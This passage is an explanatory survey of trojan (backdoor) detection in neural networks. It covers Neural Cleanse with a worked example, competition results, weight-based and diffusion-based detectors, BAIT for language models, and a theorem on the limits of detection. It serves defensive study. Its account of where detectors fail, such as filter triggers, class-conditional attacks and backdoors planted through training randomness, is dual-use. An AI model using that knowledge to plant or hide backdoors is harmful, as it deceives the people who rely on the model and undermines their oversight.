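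Interference alone is not enough, since an attempted attack may have no effect. We also need to know whether the interference made the trigger work. In the notation of Khaddaj and colleagues, a data poisoning attack that alters m examples is effective when g(m) − g(0) is large, so we compare networks trained with the altered examples to networks trained without them. For the parameter attack, we compare the success rates before and after retraining, and the rise from 70% to 99% would count as an effect.

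This definition excludes an attacker who trains many networks honestly, searches each for natural triggers and publishes the one with the most convenient weakness. Nobody has altered the data or the weights, but the attacker knows a pattern that produces the target label, and the user faces the same danger as with a planted trojan. The definition also excludes accidents, such as when a photo agency's watermark appears mainly on pictures of one class and the network may learn to respond to it exactly as if an attacker had added it. Leaving out these cases is a mistake for a user who wants a reliable network, though excluding the watermark is right for an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier committed sabotage.

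Under a history-based definition, two networks with identical weights can also differ in whether they contain a trojan, so no test of a network alone can determine whether it contains one. Training records may not be enough either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models (2022)* shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating the random numbers used in training, even if the buyer can verify that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm.

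## Recovering the three parts from a trained network

Someone who receives a trained network f does not know whether it contains a trojan or what the attacker's specification (t, A, y*) would be. Trojan detection is the attempt to infer whether f contains a trojan, what the target label y* is, and what the trigger t is. A defender who finds t and its insertion function can put the trigger into clean images and see which label f predicts, which answers the other two questions unless the pattern is a natural trigger. A defender can also learn that a network has a trojan, and even identify its target label, without finding out what the trigger looks like.

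### Neural Cleanse step by step

The best-known method of trigger inversion is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. The defender has the network and a set X₀ of clean images, and begins by assuming that the attacker used a patch. The trigger is then a mask m with a pattern p, and A is the patch formula given earlier. The mask values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that an algorithm can adjust them gradually. For each label y, the defender then looks for the smallest mask that makes the network give y to the clean images:

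$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x \in X_0} L\big(F(A(x, (m,p))),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i m_i.$$

Here F gives the network's scores, L is the loss and i numbers the pixels. The first term is low when images with the patch get the label y, and the second is low when the mask is small. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images got the label y. The search is like training, but it adjusts the trigger and keeps the network's weights fixed.

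Let s_y be the size of the mask found for label y. If the network has a trojan with target y*, the attacker's own patch is one solution to the search for y*, so the smallest mask should be no larger than that patch, or at most 9 pixels for a 3 by 3 block. For any other label, such as "seven", a patch has to turn every kind of digit into a seven without a trojan, which usually takes many more pixels.

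The last step is to check whether one mask is unusually small. The defender takes the median of the ten sizes, then the median distance from it, called the MAD, and computes an anomaly index for each label:

$$a_y = \frac{|s_y - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the ten searches give these sizes:

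| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 48 | 57 | 60 | 66 | 55 | 70 | 52 | 6 | 64 |

The median is 58.5 and the MAD is 6.0, so the denominator is 8.9. The index for label 8 is 52.5/8.9, or 5.9, so the defender concludes that the network has a trojan with target "eight". The next smallest mask, for label 1, has an index of 1.2.

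Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. Every trojaned network had a label with an index above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. In a trojaned network with 1,283 face labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no trigger. That is not surprising with so many labels, because about 2.3% of values on a bell curve lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be 29 labels here.

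Each step of the method depends on the attack definition. The patch formula fixes A. Using the same mask for images of every class assumes an all-to-one attack. The defender needs the clean images, as a sample from D, to estimate how often a candidate succeeds. The final comparison also assumes that the attacker's patch is small and that most labels have no trigger, neither of which is part of the definition.

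### When the assumptions fail

If A is a filter, the candidates may not include the attacker's trigger. The brown tint described earlier, for example, does not fit the patch formula. Other filters fit it but need a large mask. Multiplying every brightness by 0.7 is the same as blending in a black picture with a mask value of 0.3 at all 784 pixels, which gives a mask size of 235. This would be the largest mask in the example above, so the defender would look for a trojan somewhere else.

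The comparison by Popovic and colleagues shows how much this matters. Neural Cleanse detected the following shares of all-to-one trojans, with false-alarm rates of at most 5%:

| Images | Patch | Blend | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% | 90% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 70% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| ImageNet (20 classes) | 75% | 68% | 23% |

Blended triggers also cover the whole image, but the method usually found them, perhaps because networks trained on a blended picture often respond to a small, strong piece of it.

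Class-conditional attacks violate the assumption that one mask works on every class. For one-to-one patches, the detection rate fell to 7% on CIFAR-10, just above the false-alarm rate of 5%, and to zero on the ImageNet classes. Wang and colleagues had foreseen this problem, and their search over pairs of labels worked on the one MNIST network they tried.

They also tested the two assumptions behind the final comparison. In traffic-sign networks, the method failed when the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, because the mask for the target label was no smaller than the others. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own triggers. The individual searches still recovered all of these triggers, but the small masks were no longer outliers.

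### The 2022 competition

The competition organised by Mazeika and colleagues turned the three questions into separate tasks, each with a test set of 1,000 networks. The task of locating the trigger used only patch triggers. Neural Cleanse was the best of the organisers' baselines in all three tasks.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trojan? | ROC-AUC × 100 | 99.98 | 73.7 |
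| What is the target label? | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Where is the trigger? | Overlap with the true mask | 28.4% | 6.6% |

Guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 50 on this scale. Accuracy is the share of networks for which the entrant named the right label. The networks came in equal numbers from datasets with 10, 10, 43 and 100 classes, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

The third measure, intersection over union, is the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 100% for a perfect prediction and zero if the masks do not overlap. If a defender predicts a 3 by 3 block one pixel too low and one too far to the right, the predicted and true blocks share 4 pixels and together cover 14, which gives 28.6%. The winning average of 28.4% therefore looks worse than it is, although it averages good and bad predictions.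 The measure also ignores the pattern, so a defender could score 100% without knowing the trigger's colours.

The winners of the detection task computed simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and trained a small model to predict from these whether a network had a trojan, rather than looking for triggers as Neural Cleanse does. Such a method needs many networks already known to be clean or trojaned, which the competition supplied but the buyer of a single network usually lacks.

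### Naming the target label without finding the trigger

The gap between 98.6% and 28.4% partly reflects the number of possible answers. A digit network has only ten labels, but even a 3 by 3 block can be in 676 positions. A search can also find the right label but the wrong trigger, because many patterns may activate the same trojan. Mazeika and colleagues gave this as a reason not to expect perfect overlap, although they had trained their networks to ignore incorrect triggers.

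Neural Cleanse recovered triggers that differed from the originals. In the networks that Wang and colleagues had poisoned themselves, the recovered triggers were in the right place but often smaller, with a mask size of 12 instead of 16 on MNIST. In two networks from researchers who had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the method identified the right label, but the recovered triggers were in the wrong place and much smaller, with a mask size of 311 instead of 3,481 in one case. When Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to this recovered trigger, its success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

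There is also a way to find the target label that involves no trigger. The last layer of a network usually receives a list of features h and gives label i the score w_i · h + b_i, where the weights w_i and the bias b_i belong to that label alone. Suppose a trigger adds δ to the features. For the network to output y*, the following must hold for every other label j:

$$(w_{y^*} - w_j)\cdot h + (w_{y^*} - w_j)\cdot \delta + (b_{y^*} - b_j) > 0.$$

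If "three" scores 4 points higher than "eight" on a clean image, the trigger must add more than 4 points through the middle term to change the prediction to "eight". Training can achieve this by increasing the weights for "eight" in the direction of δ, and can also raise the bias. Either change shows up in the target label's weights or bias, whatever the trigger looks like.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* uses this trace. Its detector, DFBScanner, calculates up to 62 indicators for each label, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the bias, and averages a selection of them into one score per label. It then compares the list of scores with the average list for clean networks. If the two are not similar enough, it classifies the network as trojaned and reports the label with the highest score as the target. The detector never runs the network, needs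 no images and makes no explicit assumption about A. For the same reason, it cannot recover t.

In a test on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean networks with ten kinds of attack, DFBScanner detected 97.17% of the trojans with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per network. Neural Cleanse detected 45.33% with a false-alarm rate of 13.81%, and took almost four minutes for an MNIST network. In a separate test, DFBScanner also detected all 120 all-to-all networks, though these have no single target label. Its detection rate was lower on some architectures, falling to 66% for one small network type on CIFAR-10.

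These results depend on access to similar networks, which a buyer with one unusual network doesn't have. The researchers chose the indicators and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 trojaned networks, which had the same architectures and attacks as the test networks. In a variant without this reference set, DFBScanner looked for outliers in a collection of mostly clean networks of the same type and found nearly all the trojans.

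False alarms may also be a bigger problem than their rate suggests. The false-alarm rate was 4.19% on the full set of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean networks. If one in a hundred networks in a public repository had a trojan, scanning 10,000 of them at these rates would produce about 97 correct alarms and 415 false ones. Pichler and colleagues complained in 2024 that almost all papers on defences tested only trojaned networks and did not report false alarms.

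### Searching with less data and more kinds of trigger

Researchers have gradually reduced the number of clean images needed for trigger inversion. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) proposed starting from an image of a random class, or even from noise, and searching for a change that strongly activates the network's neurons. In the DFBScanner tests, this method detected only 22% of the trojans. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) showed that one clean image can be enough to recover a trigger.

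Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, removed the need for clean training images. They used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. For each pair of source and target labels, the method starts from noise and at every step nudges the emerging image x in the direction that most increases

$$\log \frac{f(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)}{f(y_{\text{source}} \mid x)},$$

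where f(y | x) is the probability that the suspect network gives to label y. It repeats this until the network gives the target label a probability of at least 0.9. The result is a candidate trigger. To measure its strength, the method adds it to images representing the source class and subtracts the average probability of the source label from that of the target label. If the target gets 0.95 and the source 0.02, for example, the strength is 0.93. The defender declares the network trojaned if the strongest pair exceeds a threshold.

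Because *DISTIL* searches all pairs, it does not assume an all-to-one attack. In tests with eleven kinds of all-to-all attack, its accuracy was between 81.3% and 90.8%. On networks from six rounds of the TrojAI programme, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.784 to 0.846. For five of these rounds, Reese and colleagues list scores between 0.86 and 0.93 for the competing teams' best inversion methods. The comparison is rough, because the teams developed their detectors for these rounds, but it suggests that doing without clean images lowers detection performance. The pairwise search is also slow. In the last of the six rounds, where networks had up to 130 classes, *DISTIL* took an average of 14.4 hours per network, although a faster version took 0.2 hours.

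Popovic and colleagues kept a small sample from D, about 32 clean images, and relaxed the assumption about A instead. Their detector, DeBackdoor, has a template for each family of insertion functions, including patches, blends, filters and warps. Within a template, it starts from a random trigger and makes small random changes, such as altering a pixel or moving a patch. It keeps changes that raise the smoothed success rate. To escape local optima, it also keeps some that lower the rate, but fewer as the search goes on. The defender only needs to run the network, not see its weights.

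DeBackdoor searches for up to 10,000 steps and normally flags the network if the smoothed success rate is above 95%. Since it evaluates each label separately, it also works when many labels have triggers. It detected 96% to 100% of the all-to-one filter trojans in the comparison above, where Neural Cleanse detected 13% to 51%. For warps, it searched for the small grid of random displacements that determines the warping field. On CIFAR-10, the best warps it found had an average smoothed success rate of 99.9% in trojaned networks and 28.8% in clean ones.

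The template does not always have to match the attack. Popovic and colleagues searched for a single noise pattern in networks whose attacker had used a second network to create different faint noise for each image. On CIFAR-10, the best patterns averaged 75.0% in networks trojaned with an all-to-one attack and 15.8% in clean ones. The two groups were perfectly separable, but the usual 95% threshold would have missed many of the trojans.

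On networks from the 2022 competition, DeBackdoor perfectly detected blend trojans on all four datasets and patch trojans on three. Its ROC-AUC for MNIST patches was only 0.9, because patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels are large enough to redraw a digit. The triggers it found for clean MNIST networks were mostly in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and whenever it named the wrong target label for a patch trojan, the label it named was "eight". Popovic and colleagues report beating every competition entry on all three tasks, but for detection this is hard to reconcile with the 0.9 on MNIST, since the winning entry scored 99.98.

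A defender can also search for the representation in which a trigger is simple. *UNICORN*, which inserts a patch after converting the image with an invertible function φ, optimises φ together with the mask and the pattern. According to Reese and colleagues, the triggers it recovered had an average success rate of 95.6% across eight kinds of attack. Optimising φ considerably widens the range of possible insertion functions, but the method still assumes that the attacker's trigger is small in some representation that the search can find.

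### The verdict of the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues called trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds, and its advantage grew with model size. Weight analysis, the alternative, was faster and worked best on smaller models when the defender had reference networks, but it became much less effective on large and complex models. DFBScanner's results do not contradict this, because it was tested only on image classifiers of modest size.

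Results depended heavily on how each team carried out the search. In the image round of February 2021, three teams using trigger inversion had ROC-AUCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. Reese and colleagues also listed limits similar to those of Neural Cleanse. The methods assume a small and consistent trigger, need a lot of computation and careful tuning, and have difficulty when several triggers share a target label.

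Part of the success with large language models came from BAIT, a detector that searches for the text the attacker wanted the model to produce and does not recover the trigger t. It reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the rounds for these models. Its developers call the method "target inversion" because the text it searches for is the counterpart of y*.

### What a detector has to know about the attack

Every method so far makes some assumption about the attack, and a theorem by Pichler and colleagues explains why. They treat detection as a hypothesis test. A training set of N examples is either clean or partly poisoned, with equal probability. An algorithm trains a network on it, and the detector must determine which kind of set was used. The detector's error rate is the average of its false-alarm and miss rates, so guessing gives 50%.

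In the basic version, the detector has only the trained network and some clean examples, like a defender who uses Neural Cleanse. The defender in the theorem also has the training set and knows the exact distribution of clean examples. That defender could train the network and draw as many clean examples as needed, so the same limits apply to anyone who has only the network, even if they collect more clean images.

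The defender doesn't know the distribution of poisoned examples, and a small case shows how much this matters. Suppose there are a million possible training examples, all equally common in clean data. The attacker picks 10,000 of them at random and draws a whole training set of 20 examples from these. The clean and poisoned distributions overlap by only 1%, but a defender who doesn't know which examples the attacker picked sees 20 ordinary examples. The only clue would be a repeated example, which has about a 2% chance of occurring. Repeats become common only when the training set has around 100 examples, the square root of 10,000, and the same square root appears in the theorem's bound on N. A defender who knew the 10,000 examples could easily detect the poisoning, because the probability that 20 clean examples would all be among them is only 10⁻⁴⁰.

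The theorem requires one detector to work against every attack of this kind, including attacks that are not trojans under the (t, A, y*) definition. The poisoned examples in the small case have no trigger and no target label, and the trained network need not misbehave. A defender who looks only for networks that satisfy some specification (t, A, y*) excludes many of the attacks that the theorem allows.

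The theorem also does not rule out detection when clean and poisoned examples never overlap. The white "x" meets this condition if the corner where it appears is dark in every clean image. A defender with the training set and exact knowledge of clean images could then find the poisoned examples by looking for bright corners. The buyer of a trained network has no training set to search, so must guess what kind of trigger to look for.
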